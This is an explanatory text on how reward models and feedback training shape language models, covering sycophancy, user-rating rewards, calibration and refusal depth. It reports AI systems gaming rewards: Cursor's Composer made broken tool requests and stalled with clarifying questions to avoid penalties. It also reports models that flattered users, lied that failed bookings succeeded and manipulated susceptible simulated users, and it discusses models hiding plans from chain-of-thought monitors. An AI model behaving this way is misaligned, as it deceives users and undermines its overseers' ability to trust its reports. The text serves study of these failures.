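Developers can also correct a known fault directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy, $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the 55-to-45 example, the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead. The policy would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before training. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell when the user is wrong. The detector is another judge, and a policy can learn to agree in ways it misses, for example by leaving out an objection.

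*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model shifts the training pressure to others. A penalty on length, for example, may favour answers that sound confident, because hedges and qualifications take up space. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in several newer reward models whose developers had trained them to ignore length. In the 2024 study of direct training methods, a length correction didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

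When Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, best-of-n chose truthful answers more often, but still far less often than with an ideal judge that always preferred them. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 answers from a deliberately sycophantic model to choose from, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time and the ideal judge about 25%. Even the ideal judge could not choose a truthful answer when there were none.

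Instructions can also make a judge worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to reward agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and wrote grading rubrics for language-model judges around them. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a small Llama model trained on rubrics that stressed these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down. When the values were chosen at random, stressing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

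### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Gao and colleagues saw no policy deliberately manipulate its judge, and thought their models were too weak to try. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could do so. Developers of more capable models can look for signs of manipulation in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

If a grader reads the reasoning and penalises a stated plan to cheat, training makes the policy less likely to write down such a plan. The policy can do this by dropping the plan or by leaving it out of the reasoning, and both get the same reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning can contain information that training discourages in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can use that information to flag or block an answer, although the written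 reasoning is never a complete record of how the model reached the answer.

OpenAI therefore tries to keep the reasoning hidden from its graders, but in some training runs for recent models it accidentally showed them the reasoning. It later published an investigation of the consequences. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the company's analysis, including its evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring.

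Training still affects the policy's reasoning when it is hidden from the grader. The grader's score affects every token the policy wrote, including the reasoning, so reasoning that leads to a successful trick becomes more probable. But training doesn't directly reward the policy for disguising that reasoning.

### A faulty filter and a faulty reward

A faulty judge does less damage as a filter than as a reward model. Suppose the judge overrates a bad answer that the model gives 0.1% of the time before training. With best-of-4, users would see that answer 0.4% of the time, and the figure would return to 0.1% if the developer switched the judge off. The policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the answer 96% of the time, even with no judge running. The error is now in the model's parameters, and it can also appear in answers to questions that the judge never scored.

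Correcting the reward model afterwards doesn't change the policy's answers until the developer trains the policy again. If the policy still writes good answers 4% of the time, further training against the corrected reward model can make them common again. If it has stopped writing them, the developer needs new demonstrations or an earlier checkpoint.

An error the policy learns in training can also be harder to find than an error in a filter. When a filter blocks harmless answers, it leaves a record of each decision, and users complain about the refusals. If the policy has learned to flatter users, there is no such record, and they may complain less. The reward model that caused the problem can't help detect it, because it gives flattering answers high scores.

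## Do users' verdicts on a live chatbot change the model?

A thumbs-up doesn't immediately change a chatbot's model. The tuned model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so if the user asks the same question in a new chat a minute later, every possible answer has the same probability as before. The developer logs the rating and may use it weeks or months later to train a new version of the model.

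Some products have a memory feature that can look like instant learning. The product stores notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later chats. This changes the answers that user gets, but not the model's parameters.

### From a rating to a later release

The developer first stores the rating with the conversation, then removes some personal information. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, which covers Gemini Notebook, says trained staff review the feedback after Google disconnects it from the user's account.

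The developer can train the policy directly on the answers users approved or rejected, with a method such as KTO, or train a reward model to predict users' ratings and use its scores in reinforcement learning. Users leave nearly all answers unrated, but the reward model can score those too. Some ratings aren't used for training and only help the developer choose between two candidate models.

The new version reaches users with the next release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its May 2024 launch, or about one every ten weeks. Each update involved new training and often combined many small changes that the company had first tested separately.

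### What rating an answer permits

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out covers new conversations, and the company doesn't train on Temporary Chats. But if a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If they press thumbs-down on a bad medical answer, for example, that may include symptoms they described earlier in the chat. Business accounts are opted out by default.

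Anthropic trains on the chats of consumers who allow it in their settings, but not on Incognito chats. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train its models. Anthropic doesn't say that this depends on the training setting, but it does say that it doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

Google's Gemini has a setting called Keep Activity. When it's off, Google won't train its models on future chats "unless you choose to send Google feedback", according to the privacy notice as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. Notebookcheck reports that Google keeps rated answers and their conversations for up to three years, and that deleting the chat history doesn't remove the copies that human reviewers have seen.

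Users can't undo a conversation's effect on a model already trained on it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that turning off the training setting excludes old and new chats from future training, but the data stays in training runs that have already started and in finished models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

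A few days later, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

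A new reward can have this effect even if the old judge stays exactly the same. Suppose the old judge scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and a judge of thumbs ratings scores it 1 above. With the old judge alone, flattery trails by 0.5. If the developer gives the old judge 60% of the weight and the new one 40%, flattery leads by

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.1$$

With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy's odds of flattery are about 1/150 of the original odds under the old judge and 2.7 times the original odds under the combined reward. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its signals or their weights.

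OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs reward may not have been the only cause. The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the use of ratings was. The first says that OpenAI already taught its models using signals such as thumbs ratings, while the second presents the thumbs reward as an addition. Both can be true if the company had previously used ratings in another way, such as choosing training examples. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, took the second account to mean that the company had not added such a reward before. In a comment reprinted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

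Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

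The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures. The expert testers were useful because their judgement didn't depend on the signal the model had trained on.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced the flattery without changing the model's parameters. On Monday it began switching ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours.

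OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early test phase for interested users. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback, although such satisfaction is much harder to measure than a click.

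### Meta's judge of Love reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed experiment on training with live reactions. The experiment used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave this reaction to about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because people who already like the chatbot may both react more and return more.

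The researchers built the judge from Llama 3 8B and trained it with binary cross-entropy on a million examples, each with up to ten conversation turns. They raised the share of examples with a Love reaction to 10%, because otherwise only about 1,000 of the million would have had one. On new data, the judge scored a message that had a Love reaction higher than one that didn't about 85% of the time.

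These reactions come from separate conversations, so the judge never gets two answers to the same prompt, as it would from an ordinary preference dataset. In a side experiment on public data, Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping one answer from each pair and labelling it good or bad. A judge trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on full pairs.

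The Love judge also predicted well how whole models would do. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against three judges, for helpfulness, safety and Love. The method was repeated best-of-4 with training on the selected answers and a KL penalty. Three versions differed only in the weight of the Love judge, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users:

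| Version | Weight of the Love judge | Love reactions compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

As relative changes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to versions, and a few people who react often can affect many prompts. The moderate version's gain may therefore be due to chance.

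A 28% increase means about 1,280 Love reactions per million prompts instead of 1,000. A Bradley-Terry scale has no natural zero, so the paper's figure of a 16% loss of helpfulness for the aggressive version means little. A gap of 0.25 on this scale between two answers to the same prompt means annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time.

The models became more cheerful. The gains in Love reactions were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also began to say goodbye too often. Users often send a Love reaction as they leave, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

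The Love judge was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues relied on the safety judge to counteract this. They conclude that the Love judge mainly captures tone and that developers shouldn't use it alone to approve a release.

### Cursor's training on accepted suggestions

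Cursor, a code editor, has a much shorter feedback loop. As a programmer types, its Tab model predicts the next change and can suggest it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report more than 400 million requests a day and explain how the company uses programmers' responses as rewards.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

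$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a policy that maximises the reward shows no suggestion when the chance of success is lower. The programmer's action supplies the reward directly, without a learned judge.

The alternative is to filter out bad suggestions. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a filter that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the Tab model not to produce bad suggestions.

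The policy gradient requires samples from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint before it can collect data for the next step. In 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give no confidence intervals. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main improvement was that programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

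Even a simple accept-or-reject signal needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Under this rule, a good suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer takes 11 seconds to consider it.

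In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the parameters and tests the new checkpoint before releasing it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The results again lack confidence intervals, so changes this small are hard to interpret.

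Composer also exploited gaps in its reward. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these attempts as failures. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The Tab model's reward also lets it avoid a penalty by doing nothing, but Cursor intended that.

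Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That is plausible for code, where a programmer can often see that something is broken, but it doesn't apply to a flattering chatbot, because users may like the flattery.

Longer tasks create another difficulty, because when a model works for hours before the user sees the result, one verdict covers hundreds of steps. Jackson and colleagues expect such verdicts to be rarer but clearer, because the user is judging a complete piece of work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct a single step. The company inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model went wrong, and records the probabilities the model then gives to each token. Training then teaches the model to give similar probabilities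 without the hint. The announcement doesn't mention live user verdicts.

### Models that manipulated simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that even if only a few users' ratings reward bad behaviour, a model can learn to behave badly with just those users.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training, and trained it repeatedly with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. In another, they asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed without their knowledge. In a third, they asked whether to try something harmful, and in a fourth, they asked political questions.

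Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence when the user wanted encouragement, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In the first experiments all the users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. For the therapy setting, the researchers therefore made only some users susceptible and gave the model a short description of each user's character. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible.

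Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of good advice. A model that always gives good advice gets approval 98% of the time, and one that always gives harmful encouragement gets it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of gets approval every time. Training rewards that improvement over always giving good advice, even though it is only two percentage points. The harmful behavior is easy to overlook because 98 of every 100 conversations look fine.

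Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained models and the original. When 2% of users were susceptible, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but didn't stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the total. A developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

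Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model replaced lies about failed bookings with another kind of deception, which the filter missed more often. It began to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made them reward harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that one setting, in which users enjoy the harmful activity and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to identify and exploit a minority of susceptible users, if they exist and the conversation reveals who they are. It doesn't show how many real users would reward such answers. Paid labellers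 are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

### Who rates, and what a rating measures

Live ratings are plentiful and come from people with real problems. The 100,000 Love reactions in Meta's training set correspond to about 100 million messages, while InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Users also know what a paid labeller can only guess, such as whether a suggested change is the one they were about to make.

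Few people rate anything, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose 10% of users enjoy flattery and rate one answer in 100, while everyone else rates one in 1,000. The users who enjoy flattery then supply 53% of the ratings. More ratings would make the estimate of users' preferences more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

A rating also records approval at one moment, often before the user can know whether the answer helped. The user with the failed booking gives a thumbs-up and learns only at the airport that the booking failed. Cursor's measure of whether edits stay in the code is better because it reflects some of the later consequences. Nobody has an equally convenient measure for relationship advice, and training on Love reactions had its largest effect in emotional conversations.

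The ratings also depend on what earlier versions of the model did. People can rate only the answers they see, and a conversation can change what they want before they rate it. If users who dislike flattery leave, the data for the next version will lack their ratings and make flattery look more popular than it is. A developer can't detect this from the ratings alone and needs other evidence, such as reviews by expert testers or follow-up surveys that include people who have stopped using the product.

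Users' verdicts are safest as a training reward when users can quickly check the result, as with a code suggestion. The GPT-4o update is a strong reason to give these verdicts little weight in open-ended conversation, and to judge the resulting model by something other than users' approval.

### Verdicts from safety classifiers

Classifiers also give yes-or-no verdicts on live conversations. Anthropic says it may use conversations its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. It lists this use separately from the user's choice to allow training. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

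These terms cover models that detect misuse, but they don't say that a classifier's verdict on a live chat becomes a reward for Claude. A stronger model's safety verdicts were used to train Claude to write its hidden self-assessments, so safety judgements can change the chatbot's own parameters. Anthropic's consumer pages don't say whether any of that training data came from flagged customer chats.

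OpenAI says that training on users' content helps make its models safer, without mentioning classifier verdicts. Google says that even with Keep Activity off, it uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. That statement allows for safety checks but leaves unclear whether their results are used in training.

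## How does the finished system differ from the base model?

The measured difference depends on how researchers prompt the base model. If they give the base model and the tuned model the same prompts, they measure the total effect of tuning. This favors the tuned model, because a base model can fail simply by continuing a question instead of answering it. If they first give the base model a prompt that makes an answer the natural continuation, the remaining gap is what tuning adds beyond a good prompt.

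Comparing the tuned model with the complete product measures the effect of classifiers and system prompts. That effect can be large, as Claude Fable 5's blocked answers to graduate-level science questions showed. Most published research compares models without these additions.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time when GPT-3 was given no helpful prompt. Two of the researchers then each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they chose the text that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. With that text added, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

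On the Bradley-Terry scale, 85% corresponds to a lead of 1.73 and 71% to a lead of 0.90. By that measure, an hour's work on a prompt closed about half the gap.

Labellers even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Doing what the customer asked counted for more than knowledge, because about 46% of the customers' requests were for new text, such as a story, and only about 12% were open questions. The result therefore doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more. Most of the prompts came from people who were using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same when the researchers used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

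Tuning also made the answers more accurate. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3's answers included invented information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Some benchmark scores fell, and mixing pretraining text into the training only partly restored them.

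Training made InstructGPT better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including bad ones, as the results on offensive text show. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so the reward model gave high scores to outputs that followed instructions, even bad ones.

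InstructGPT also followed instructions of kinds that were rare in its training data. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet when asked for a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT could write one. GPT-3 responded to the same request with three more story ideas. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the point, and they say InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

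The tuned model, InstructGPT, had its own faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered the theories of "some experts". When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were "too many unpredictable factors involved" to say. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to give hedged answers higher scores because they had told labellers to reward humility.

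OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after tuning. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions. The exam result predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, so it may not hold for later models.

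### Why confidence becomes less reliable

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability GPT-4 gave each letter from A to D with how often that letter was right. The base model was highly calibrated, but the tuned model was significantly less so. The test uses the model's internal probabilities, so a model that often hedges in its wording can still fail it.

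The difference follows from what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and that for these questions answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives A a probability of $q$, the average loss in pretraining is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1 - q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the calibrated value. A model that gave A 70% would have a loss of 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673.

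Now suppose a judge pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q$$

Expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy always answers A with complete confidence, and is wrong 40% of the time. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy answers A with 92% probability. Its accuracy is 58%, compared with 52% for the calibrated model, so training can make a model more accurate while making its confidence less informative.

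*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to free-text answers. It proves that a model is calibrated if and only if no correction of a certain simple kind, such as lowering every 70% confidence to 60%, would reduce its loss. It assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the network to learn. To make such a correction, the network must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but not in models trained on rewards or models that reason at length first.

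To test this, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

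Comparing versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate the effects of the tuning stages. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't.

Base models became underconfident when they worked through grade-school maths problems before answering. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples.

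*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers also makes models more overconfident on maths tests, although the models it studied were already badly overconfident when that training began. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to the benchmarks developers use to measure progress. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

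### Most tokens stay the same

Another way to measure the effect of tuning is to count the words it changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had tuned models answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

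The tokens outside the top three were mostly words related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". Words that carried knowledge were usually the base model's first choice too. In an answer about a dog breed, these included "Chihuahua" and details of its size. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and became more alike as it went on.

These percentages make the models look more similar than they are, because the base model is always continuing text that the tuned model has written. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the base model's first choice would differ from the tuned model's after four or five tokens on average, and from there it would write a different answer. It would actually diverge sooner, since the disagreements cluster at the beginning. The percentages therefore show that a base model can continue a good answer, which is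 easier than writing one from the start.

Lin and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the base model had to write the whole answer. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three example exchanges before the user's request. The example answers are written in the style of a chatbot, opening with an acknowledgment of the request, then listing the details and closing with a summary and a disclaimer. With this prompt, base models matched or beat two tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

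Prompting worked better here than it did with GPT-3 in 2022. The base models were newer, and the examples in the prompt copied the style that tuned models had learned from human preferences, so the prompted models got some of the benefit of that earlier tuning. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning, so a tie with the tuned models of 2023 is little evidence that prompting would match today's.

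Even if tuning mainly changes style, that change may matter a great deal. Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style isn't superficial, because presentation affects how useful an answer is. He shows two explanations of RLHF by Tülu 3 70B, one from before preference tuning and one from after. The earlier version writes four paragraphs of plain prose, while the later one gives similar information in a longer answer with numbered points and bold headings. Lambert also says that many developers took such tuning too far, improving their models' scores in chat tests but harming their maths or coding.

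### Refusals depend on the first few words

The effects of safety training are also concentrated at the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how chat models responded to 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a tuned version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

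The researchers then measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Training had made the models very unlikely to begin such an answer, but had changed much less about how they would continue one.

They also compared the tuned models with base models whose answers were made to begin with a refusal. On its own, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually follows this kind of apology, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

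Neither stage of training does much to teach the policy anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write demonstrations don't start to fulfil a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores only what the policy writes, so once the policy opens with a refusal nearly every time, there is almost never a harmful answer to penalise.

A different training method can affect later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues added artificial examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal, which increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that lowers the probability of the tokens in an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, this effect was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO, averaged over three models. Shallow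 refusals therefore result from how developers have usually trained these models.

### Fewer different answers

A base model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and tuning reduces the variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. They trained a copy with GRPO on maths problems, without a supervised stage, then sampled 16 answers from each model to each of 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The base model's 16 answers to a problem had 15.6 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model, which usually began with "Alright, I have this problem".

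It also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, and its answers were twice as long.

Preference training also reduces variety when it amplifies a weak preference, as it can with flattery. Suppose a base model asked for a poem writes a sonnet half the time and a limerick half the time, and 55% of labellers prefer the sonnet. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy writes a sonnet 88% of the time. A reader who likes limericks would then seldom get one without asking, although 45% of labellers preferred the limerick.

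Tuning may also make different companies' chatbots sound alike. Lin and colleagues examined three pairs of base and tuned models, built on Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that tuning made many of the same words more likely in all three, such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". These were small models from 2023, and the finding concerns phrasing, so chatbots that share these words could still give different advice.

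### Does reinforcement learning teach new reasoning?

Researchers disagree most about reasoning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models much better at maths and programming. The dispute is over whether the model learns new ways to solve problems or only becomes more reliable at what it could already do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved".

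Much of the argument turns on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning often raised this share only when $k$ was small. According to the summary in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), the trained models often did worse than their base models when both had many attempts.

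An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After training, the model solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other. This raises the average success rate on a single attempt from 5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

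People who think that reinforcement learning only selects among existing abilities see this as strong evidence, because a base model that finds the solution somewhere in 256 attempts evidently had the ability before that training. But a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound, since an answer can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts at each.

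Other researchers reply that training combines simple skills into new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves the small steps a model can already perform, and that this produces long chains of reasoning the base model didn't have. This is plausible because improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't solve it. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time.

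The same paper cites studies in which pass@k improved substantially after training, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. The survey mentions the possible explanation that trained models beat their base models only on complex tasks. That would make sense, since a base model can solve a short problem by trying often enough, but its chances shrink quickly as the number of steps grows.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

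Training raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out which changes in the model's answers produced this improvement, Zhang and colleagues looked for smaller interventions that would do the same for the base model.

One way to test whether reinforcement learning only exaggerates the base model's existing preferences is to exaggerate them directly. *Power sampling* does this by raising each answer's probability to a power, here 4, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. An answer distribution of 60%, 30% and 10% becomes about 94%, 6% and 0.1%. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems than AIME, this improved three base models by 2 to 4 percentage points but left them about 8 to 12 points behind the trained versions. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The method favours the answer the base model gives most often, which is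 usually wrong on hard problems. In reinforcement learning, a judge can reward a correct answer even if the base model rarely gives it.

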